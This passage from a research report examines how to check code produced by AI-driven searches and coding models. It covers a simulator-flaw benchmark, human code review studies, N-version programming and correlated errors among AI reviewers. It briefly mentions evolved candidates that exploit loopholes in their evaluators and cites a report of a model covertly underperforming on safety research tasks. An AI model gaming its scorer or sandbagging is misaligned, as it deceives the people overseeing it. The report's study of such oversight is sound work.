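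| Model | Judgment, sound simulator | Upheld | Overturned | Judgment, flawed simulator | Disposition | Identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 96% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 | 64% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 63 | +33 | 55% |
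| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 82 | 45 | 63 | +18 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 97 | 23 | 60 | +37 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 99 | 18 | 59 | +40 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 83 | 22 | 52 | +30 | 58% |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 97 | 6 | 51 | +45 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97 | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 | 10% |

Almost every model was nearly perfect with a sound simulator, so a test with good data would not have distinguished them. With the flawed simulator, GPT-6 Astra lost only 5 points and GPT-6.1 Sol lost 14, while every other model lost at least 23. Several did little better than if they had accepted all of the simulator's recommendations.

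Models that identified the flaw did not always choose the right design. Grok 4.7 identified it nearly as often as the two leaders but scored only 67. Across all the models, 1,238 answers identified the flaw, and 319 of those, about a quarter, still chose the wrong design. Most of the 319 kept a bad recommendation, but 102 abandoned a good one. Among the eight models for which Hwang and colleagues measured the slowdown, the slowest requests typically took 14% longer than under the best design when a model abandoned a good recommendation, and 24% longer when it kept a bad one.

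Choosing well on the network problem involved estimating how much a flaw mattered. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated that sharing the connection would raise the handover time from 2.83 to about 3.03 seconds, and kept its recommendation because this was still below 3.47 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash made a similar estimate for the larger transfers and correctly switched. For the smaller transfers, it identified the same flaw, predicted severe congestion, and switched to the slower design without calculating anything.

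Telling a model to look for flaws can simply make it more suspicious. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to read the simulator's code and compare it with the system description before choosing. With this instruction, it identified the flaw in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112, and solved 59 of 87 overturned problems, up from 34. But it solved 60 upheld problems, down from 76, so its judgment score rose by only 5 points.

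Hwang and colleagues designed SIRIS so that half its problems are overturned, and nobody knows the share in practice. If only 5% of simulator flaws changed the winner, a reviewer who always followed the simulator would be right 95% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra would be right about 92% of the time if its accuracies on SIRIS held. Whether a suspicious reviewer helps depends on how often simulator flaws change the winner and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

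SIRIS also measures answers against another simulator, not a real server. Dwivedula and colleagues did test on real hardware, using rules that decide which data a computer keeps in its fastest memory. They ran the search on an emulator, an ordinary two-processor machine with part of its memory slowed down, and then moved the best rules to a machine with the real slower memory. One rule beat a strong handwritten rule by 14.2% on the workload used in its search and matched it on the others. Two more rules did at least as well as the handwritten rule on most workloads, but one of them reached only 96% of its performance on the workload it had evolved on. The emulator was therefore a good guide here, though real chips with slowed memory imitate the target hardware more closely than most simulators can.

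### Which check could catch which fault

The faults in these experiments fall into four groups. The first is violations of execution safety. The second is integration violations, where the code runs but breaks the rules of the system around it. The third is exploited evaluators, where a candidate gains points through a loophole in the scoring. The fourth is simulation gaps, which are differences between the simulator and the live system that can change which candidate is best.

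| Fault | Example | Why the evaluator missed it | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution safety | Memory freed twice | No test deleted an item by name | Tests of every function with a memory checker running, or a language that rules out the error |
| Integration violation | 16 bytes declared, up to 40 used | It trusted the declared figure | Measuring the memory actually used, and making shared values impossible to overwrite |
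| Exploited evaluator | Data left out to save money | It counted cost but not delivery | Pass-or-fail rules outside the editable code, and a second measure that the search does not optimize |
| Simulation gap | One shared connection treated as many | The error was in the simulator itself | A trial on real hardware, then a canary |

The groups overlap. The metadata error belongs to two of them because it broke libCacheSim's rules and also raised the score. Overfitting is a kind of simulation gap in which the recorded workload, rather than the model of the machine, differs from the live system.

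A good set of tests would probably have caught the double-free bug, and a reviewer could have spotted the mismatch between 16 and 40 bytes. The experiments therefore measure the fault rate of code straight from a search, which is likely higher than the rate after a mature operator's full release process. Nobody has put a batch of evolved heuristics through such a process and counted the faults at each stage. Some of the models are also out of date, since OpenAI has released several successors to GPT-5, including those in SIRIS.

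But production could also be harder than the laboratory. libCacheSim has documented requirements for its heuristics, while a large company's scheduler may depend on conventions that nobody has written down. The researchers were also looking for faults, and Dwivedula and colleagues found the metadata error by reading the code after every rule had compiled, run and received a score. An engineer facing a release deadline might not read the code as closely if it had scored well.

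## What studies of human code review show

An ordinary reviewer might or might not have noticed the misreported memory in those caching rules. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how many defects reviewers find, but nearly always in code that people wrote.

### Formal inspection and reading speed

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the method IBM used for large programs. A code inspection is a meeting of about four people: a trained moderator, the program's designer, the coder and a tester. Each studies the material beforehand with a checklist of common errors. At the meeting, one person explains the program, covering every branch, while the others look for errors. They record what they find and leave the repairs for later. Sessions last two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that. For systems code, Fagan allowed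 an hour of preparation for every 125 lines and an hour of meeting for every 150.

The insurance company Aetna tried the method on a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the programmers' own testing found 8 more. No more appeared in acceptance tests or six months of use, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, while Aetna's estimating software had predicted 62. In a separate IBM study, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code that engineers had checked in a less formal walk-through.

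The 82% figure comes from one program and counts only errors that somebody eventually found. A defect that nothing triggered in six months would be missing from the total. Fagan also warned that IBM's results might not hold elsewhere.

Later research supports Fagan's slow pace. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, by developers who followed the Personal Software Process, in which people review their own work. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. Reading speed still made a difference after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developers' ability, so better programmers reading more slowly doesn't fully explain the result.

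AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, at under 500 lines an hour. Its evidence is that reviewers of large changes found fewer defects per line. Large changes often contain routine code with fewer defects to find, which could explain part of that drop.

### What reviewers comment on

Few companies still hold inspection meetings. In the lighter kind of review that replaced them, the author posts a change in an online tool, and one or more colleagues comment when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

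Among both the programmers and the managers, 44% gave finding defects as the main reason for review, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, and most of those pointed out simple slips such as a forgotten corner case. Only six concerned high-level problems, and five concerned security.

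These counts may understate the value of review, because they give a comment that prevents an outage the same weight as a comment about style. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they would have missed a bug that a reviewer raised in one comment and the programmer fixed without replying. Nobody knows how many defects the reviewers overlooked, so the 14% figure is not a detection rate.

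Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it, and the interviews suggest that this is why they find so few deep problems. Questions and answers about what the code did and why made up the second-largest group of comments. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. When the written description was not enough, reviewers went to see the author in 20% to 40% of cases, which they could not do for an evolved heuristic because it has no author.

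Google reviews code faster than most companies. For *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analyzed nine million changes made there between 2014 and 2016, interviewed 12 employees, and surveyed 44 developers about a change each had recently submitted. The median change was 24 lines, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. Half of the reviews were finished within four hours. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

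All 44 developers in a study of code review at Google considered it valuable, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug. An early employee told the researchers that Google had introduced review mainly to make engineers write code that others could understand. Google's developers made about 20,000 changes each workday, though, so even at a rate of two in 44, reviewers would have found about 900 bugs a day. The sample is small, so the true share of changes in which reviewers found a bug could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

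Google required a review of every change to its main codebase. If that rule still applied when AlphaEvolve's seven-line scoring function went into Borg, at least one person approved it.

### Review and later defects

Researchers can also judge review by whether reviewed code has fewer defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, did this for four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a directory of code), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after the release. They used regression to estimate how defects varied with review, allowing for the component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

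Components with a larger share of reviewed changes had fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. In the other two releases, this share did not significantly improve the model. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares components in which every change was reviewed with all the others, without the regression's adjustments.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a later defect | Other components with a later defect |
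|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The difference is large only in Qt 5.1.0, and it is reversed in VTK and ITK. These raw comparisons can mislead, because a component that nobody has changed for months has had little chance to acquire new defects. They do show that full review does not guarantee code without defects, since nearly nine in ten of the defective components in Qt 5.0.0 had passed a review at every change.

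The amount of discussion predicted defects more consistently. In all three releases with enough data to test, fully reviewed components had more defects when more of their changes were approved without discussion. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted up to five extra defects for a component whose authors had approved at least 84% of the changes themselves.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis behind these links on the Qt data, then applied it to Google's Chrome browser. The estimated effect of review varied from release to release and depended on which measures the analysts kept in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Part of the problem is that the measures are correlated. A busy component tends to have more authors, more reviews and more defects, so a regression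 cannot reliably separate the effect of reviews from that of the number of authors. McIntosh, whom Krutauz and colleagues consulted, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than older measures such as size and earlier defects.

Review could still prevent many defects even if such data don't show it. Reviewers had examined 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0.0, which left little unreviewed code for comparison. They may also take more care over components that have had problems before, which would hide some of the benefit.

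Reviewers' expertise may also matter. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* examined six releases of Qt and the cloud software OpenStack, and found more defects in components where a larger share of the reviewers lacked expertise in that component. Some of the same doubts apply to this analysis, but its finding fits what Microsoft's programmers said about knowing the files.

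### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

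He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They attribute a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, but they can't tell how much of the remaining growth also came from AI.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The next table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

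| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on the change | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were commenting on about two-thirds more changes than before, but roughly nine times as many changes had no human review. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, covering 84% of pull requests by the end. Some of the approvals without comments may have followed a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

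Reviews with comments did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with review comments took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is somewhat reassuring, because a large increase in obviously broken code would probably have produced more reverts.

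But engineers can also respond to a defect by writing a repair, changing a setting or turning off a feature flag instead of reverting a change. In the researchers' model, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers make 2.6 times as many bug fixes each as they did earlier, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The data do not link a fix to the change that caused the problem, so some of those fixes may have repaired old defects. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this test would miss failures that appeared later and repairs by somebody else.

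The revert figures have a similar gap, because He and colleagues counted the pull requests that undid something without tracing which earlier change each one undid. They therefore cannot say whether developers reverted AI-written changes more often than handwritten ones. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, but their share of pull requests fell because other pull requests increased faster. The share also counts reverting a misspelled label the same as reverting a change that caused an outage.

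For a heuristic, the largest omission from the share of changes reverted is harm that nobody notices. If a new scheduling rule strands 1% more memory, no program crashes and no customer complains, so nobody has a reason to revert it. A latent defect also causes no reverts until something triggers it. If fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer faults that deserve a revert, and the share would fall even though the code had not improved.

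### Do reviewers trust AI-written code too much?

He and colleagues used the company's labels for a limited test, comparing labeled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month and adjusting for size. After the order to double output, the labeled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They were just as likely to receive a human review and needed no more rounds of revision. Reviewers do not seem to have scrutinized AI-written code less than other code. He and colleagues also cite studies of AI agents which found that people accept fewer of the agents' pull requests.

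Neither result shows how many defects people caught. The labeled changes may have been harder to understand, which would explain the extra comments, and by the end there were few unlabeled changes left for comparison. Measuring a detection rate requires code with known faults. Researchers could plant faults in a set of evolved rules and give reviewers the same rules with or without an AI label, a written explanation or a high simulator score. A high score may make reviewers less careful, so its effect should be tested separately. He and colleagues also cite warnings from older automation research that people rely too much on a system when they cannot keep up with supervising it.

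### Releases, surveys and vendor data

Two summaries of a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) report that AI increased coding far more than software releases. *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that AI agents increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) gives increases of up to 180% in coding activity and 30% in releases. The figures may differ because the summaries use different measures or different versions of the paper.

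Hyrax concludes that review is the bottleneck, but slow testing, wordier code and projects that nobody intended to release are other possible explanations. Whatever the cause, each release now contains more new work. On MIT Sloan's figures, the amount per release could have more than doubled (2.8 divided by 1.3 is about 2.2). When a release causes a problem, engineers have more changes to search through.

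Surveys cover failures that a count of reverts would miss. Google's DORA program asks people who build software how quickly and how often they deliver changes (throughput) and how often those changes cause failures or unplanned repairs (stability). Its 2025 report found that 90% of respondents used AI at work, and it linked AI use to higher throughput but lower stability. Respondents gave their estimates from memory, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways. The result still seems to conflict with the flat revert share at He and colleagues' company, but both could be true if most of the extra failures end in repairs instead of reverts.

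Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, has published more alarming numbers from its customers' systems. Hyrax (2026) reports that Faros found a 243% rise in incidents per pull request across 22,000 developers, and a 31.3% rise in merges with no review. A year earlier, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Faros found that teams using a lot of AI merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time on review. Their bugs rose by only 9%, and organization-wide DORA measures stayed flat.

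These figures are weaker evidence than He and colleagues' study, even though they cover many more developers. Faros benefits if companies worry about what they aren't measuring, and its customers are not a random sample of software companies. An increase of 31.3% means little without a starting point, because it could be a rise from 2% to 2.6% of merges or from 30% to 39%. Incident counts are especially hard to compare over time, because a company's rate will jump if it starts recording minor alerts as incidents, even if the code hasn't changed. He and colleagues published their statistical methods and tested several other explanations for their main result, so readers can judge how far to trust it.

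### Reading a 40-line evolved rule

None of these studies involved evolved heuristics, but they indicate what a reviewer could do with one. Suppose a search produces a 40-line scoring function for a cluster scheduler. Most of the lines calculate how well a job fits a machine, as a number *f* between 0 and 1. The last line subtracts a penalty based on *r*, the number of jobs that started on the machine in the past minute:

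score = *f* − 0.37*r*

The reviewer can first check that *f* always stays between 0 and 1, even for a job that requests no memory. The reviewer can also check that the code uses free memory, not total memory, where it should, and that both figures are in the same units. With 40 lines of code, the reviewer can also look for side effects, checking that the function reads information about the machine without changing it, and confirm that its loops always end. Checks like these would have caught several faults in the caching experiments, including the rules that overwrote the simulator's own fields.

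The reviewer can also work out the effect of the 0.37. Two machines can differ in fit by at most 1, and three recent starts subtract 1.11 from a machine's score, so a machine with three more recent starts than another always ranks lower, however well the job fits. If the constant were 0.30, three starts would subtract 0.90, and a machine with a much better fit could still rank higher.

The reviewer cannot tell from the code which of those constants is better. That depends on how much newly started jobs slow each other down on these machines and on how often jobs arrive in bursts. A person who wrote the rule might explain that jobs read most of their data in the first minute, and the reviewer could check that claim. If a search produced the rule, the only explanation may be that 0.37 scored best.

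Fagan defines an error as anything that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving its expected or specified results. The only specification for the constant 0.37 is the evaluator's score. One of Fagan's checklists includes the question "Are All Constants Defined?", and 0.37 passes because the question doesn't cover whether the value is right.

Unfamiliar load is harder still. In the recordings used for the search, *r* may nearly always have been 0 or 1, in which case fit would have decided most placements. After a power failure, thousands of jobs restart together, and *r* might range from 0 to 10. The penalty would then outweigh fit almost everywhere, so the scheduler would spread jobs out and strand the capacity the rule was meant to save. A reviewer who thinks of power failures could predict this from the formula.

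Some problems depend on code outside the 40 lines. Each placement should raise *r* on the chosen machine, making the next job more likely to go elsewhere. But if another part of the scheduler updates *r* only every ten seconds, a quiet machine will keep looking quiet, and many jobs in a row may go to it. The double-free bug in the caching experiments also depended on what other code did.

Readable code lets a reviewer establish what a rule computes and what it can damage directly. But whether the whole system will run well with that rule depends on the workload and the surrounding software, so a reviewer could understand every line and still misjudge how the system will perform.

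Reviewers can narrow this gap if they ask for more than the code. The engineer could score the rule again with 0.30 and 0.45 in place of 0.37. If the results hardly change, the exact value needs no explanation. If they fall sharply on either side, the constant may be fitted to one recording. The engineer could also delete the penalty and see whether anything gets worse, since an unnecessary line makes the rule harder to understand. Because the evaluator replaces a specification, somebody should review it along with the rule, including which workloads it covers and what it leaves out. The engineer who wrote the evaluator would be the natural person to take the designer's role in Fagan's meeting.

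The length of the code limits how well people can review it. At 200 lines an hour, one person can read the 40-line rule in 12 minutes. But the programs GPT-5 wrote in the Berkeley group's searches were, on average, longer than AgileConnection's maximum for one review.

The number of rules matters even more. At Fagan's rates, four people would spend a total of about two hours and 20 minutes preparing for and inspecting the 40 lines, which is little time for a rule that will run on a whole fleet for a year. If an operator evolved a separate rule for each of the 106 caching workloads that Dwivedula and colleagues tested, and replaced them all every week, inspection would take about 250 hours of staff time a week, or six full-time jobs. Having one person read each rule would reduce that to 21 hours, though every replacement would be unfamiliar code.

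## Whether a second AI model can check the first

If people cannot read every evolved rule, an operator could have a second AI model review the code, write tests for it, or write its own version from the same specification so that software can compare the two. These checks cost little, but they are much less effective if the second model tends to make mistakes in the same places as the first.

### How correlation weakens a second check

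Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 90% of what the first one overlooks, and together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both overlook is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 get past both reviewers instead of 10, and the second reviewer overlooks more than half of the faults that the first one missed.

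Reviewers that never communicate can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder for everyone. Suppose a fifth of all faults are hard, and each reviewer misses 42% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 10% of faults overall. Two reviewers working separately would both miss about 3.6%, compared with 1% if all faults were equally hard. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) credits this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee, who worked it out for programs written by separate teams.

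### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Its advocates often assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with students at two American universities, who wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

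Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If failures at these rates were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 127 inputs, and three or more on less than one input. The actual counts were 1,255 and 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

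About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one of their programs fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined involved programs from both universities, so having the same teacher cannot explain them.

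Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students at UCLA, objected strongly. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed no proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also pointed to their own six-program experiment, in which only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

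In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 entry tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Their specification was short because it let the programmer choose the algorithms, while UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of them. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics did, using 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and, like Knight and Leveson, rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

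The reply is convincing on independence, but neither experiment shows that voting is useless. According to the reply, an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Voting removed most failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a far safer system.

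### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

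Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than needed to cover them when the points lie almost in a line. Programs written by different companies' models and in different languages made this mistake.

Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures each and had at most 419, although the worst single program had 10,469. Voting therefore removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

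*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 mostly older models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking the same model to be creative is a poor substitute for using another model. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where an operator most needs a second check.

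But the groups drawn from a single model solved more problems in total than the mixed groups (94% against 91%), probably because strong models contributed more programs to the single-model groups. An operator who replaces a strong checker with a weaker one for variety could therefore lose more than they gain.

Correlated errors also appear when models judge instead of writing code. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models that labeled the same texts. With *k* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

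*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

which gives 2.2 for this panel. However many judges one added at the same correlation, the result would never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independence predicts less than one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those are errors in predicting events, so the figure should not go straight into the formula for missed faults.

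Researchers disagree about whether better models' mistakes will overlap less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The second result is probably more relevant to code, because the first comes largely from multiple-choice questions, where models that rule out the obviously wrong options can all choose the same plausible wrong one.

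An operator could also have several models review each rule and send it to a person if any of them objects, instead of taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. Acting on any objection would catch more faults than a majority vote, but each extra reviewer would add false alarms.

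### What AI reviewers catch and what they break

AI reviewers do very well on short programs with a clear specification. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models judge correct and faulty versions of small Python and Java functions. The models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. Some of their apparent false alarms were right, because dozens of programs the benchmark labeled correct were defective. After Farrag corrected the benchmark's label errors, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and repair the fault.

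Whether a 5.9% false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how common faults are. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, the reviewers raise about ten correct alarms and five false ones. If only one in 100 is faulty, they raise nearly six false alarms for each correct one, and the engineers who must investigate the alarms may stop taking them seriously.

Letting the reviewer edit the code is riskier. When Farrag's reviewers wrongly rejected a correct program and proposed a repair, 29% of the repaired programs failed their tests or did not run. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which their makers have since replaced. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a reviewer that could not run the code returned a final version of each.

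| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing drafts, so a second look by the same model can be worthwhile. A different, stronger model repaired five more. Each reviewer repaired only three of Claude's ten failing drafts. The prompt required the reviewer to always submit a whole program, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. An operator can avoid most of the damage from such rewriting by letting the reviewer object to a rule but not change it.

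Models may also overrate their own work. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was more inclined to judge its own solutions correct than those of most other models. A model that misread a problem while solving it may well misread it again while reviewing the answer.

### AI review in everyday use

Developers ignore or reject many AI review comments on real projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and found that developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the suggestion was wrong, redundant or irrelevant. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted on 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from several older tools, compared with 60% of human comments.

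Some companies report better results with their own tools. OpenAI says its automated reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent, Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports that developers at the appliance maker Beko resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but warns that closing a comment is not the same as repairing a fault. Like the counts of human review comments, these percentages do not measure the share of faults detected.

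*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. It attributes the lower rate to noisy AI comments, but maintainers may also let AI tools review the changes they care least about.

Trębacz (2025) reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks all of the company's internal pull requests, and that the same Codex model both writes and reviews code. Trębacz also says that people have started to rely on the AI review as their check. If engineers read less carefully after a clean AI review, their misses also become correlated with the AI's, and adding the AI reviewer could weaken the whole process.

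### Tests written by the same model

A model that has misunderstood a task can repeat its mistake in the tests it writes. Suppose a model writes a scheduling rule that assumes free memory is in gigabytes when the scheduler reports it in megabytes. If the model also writes the tests, they will probably use gigabytes too, and the rule will pass them all. Meta's kernel files carry the same risk because they include their own reference code.

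Evidence from human programmers supports this. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment on eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. Tests can also reject good code, as a model's own tests did in a 2025 study that Farrag cites.

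A test file can check nothing. Farrag found that a widely used set of programming problems came with tests that the checking software loaded but never ran. All 533 correct entries passed, and so did 252 faulty programs. Once Farrag ran the tests properly, no faulty program passed.

Nogueira and colleagues used AI to produce test inputs, where its mistakes do less damage. One AI agent wrote scripts to generate the inputs, another checked that they were valid, and human-written solutions supplied the expected results. The researchers then made small deliberate changes to those solutions, and the tests detected 86% of the changes. An operator can use the same method, called mutation testing, to find out whether AI-written tests detect errors.

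### Making the second check more independent

Using a model from a different family helps somewhat if it is about as capable as the first. The two may still miss the same flaws, because models learn from much of the same text and code. A model may also do worse work than it can without saying so, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

A second model's review helps more if a person writes the specification before the search starts and gives the reviewing model that document instead of the writing model's explanation of its code. But an ambiguous specification can still mislead every model that reads it. Some of the failures Ron and colleagues found came from an unclear definition of an angle.

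In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule that must hold for every input, and software generates thousands of inputs in search of an exception, so nobody has to supply an expected result for each one. A rule that a cache's actual memory use never exceeds its limit would have exposed the metadata error in the caching experiments. A rule that every score from a scheduler is a finite number would expose the division by zero when a job requests no memory. These tests cover only the properties that somebody thought to state. Proof checkers provide stronger assurance because they accept only valid proofs, whichever model wrote them.

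Comparing code with a rival version is more useful for a calculation than for a heuristic. Two good scheduling rules can send the same job to different machines, so a disagreement does not show that either is wrong. When there is a right answer, as in adding up a machine's free memory, disagreements can help people find faults. Farrag examined 82 cases in which a reviewer's repair and the supposedly correct original gave different results. The specification supported the repair in 57 cases and the original in two.

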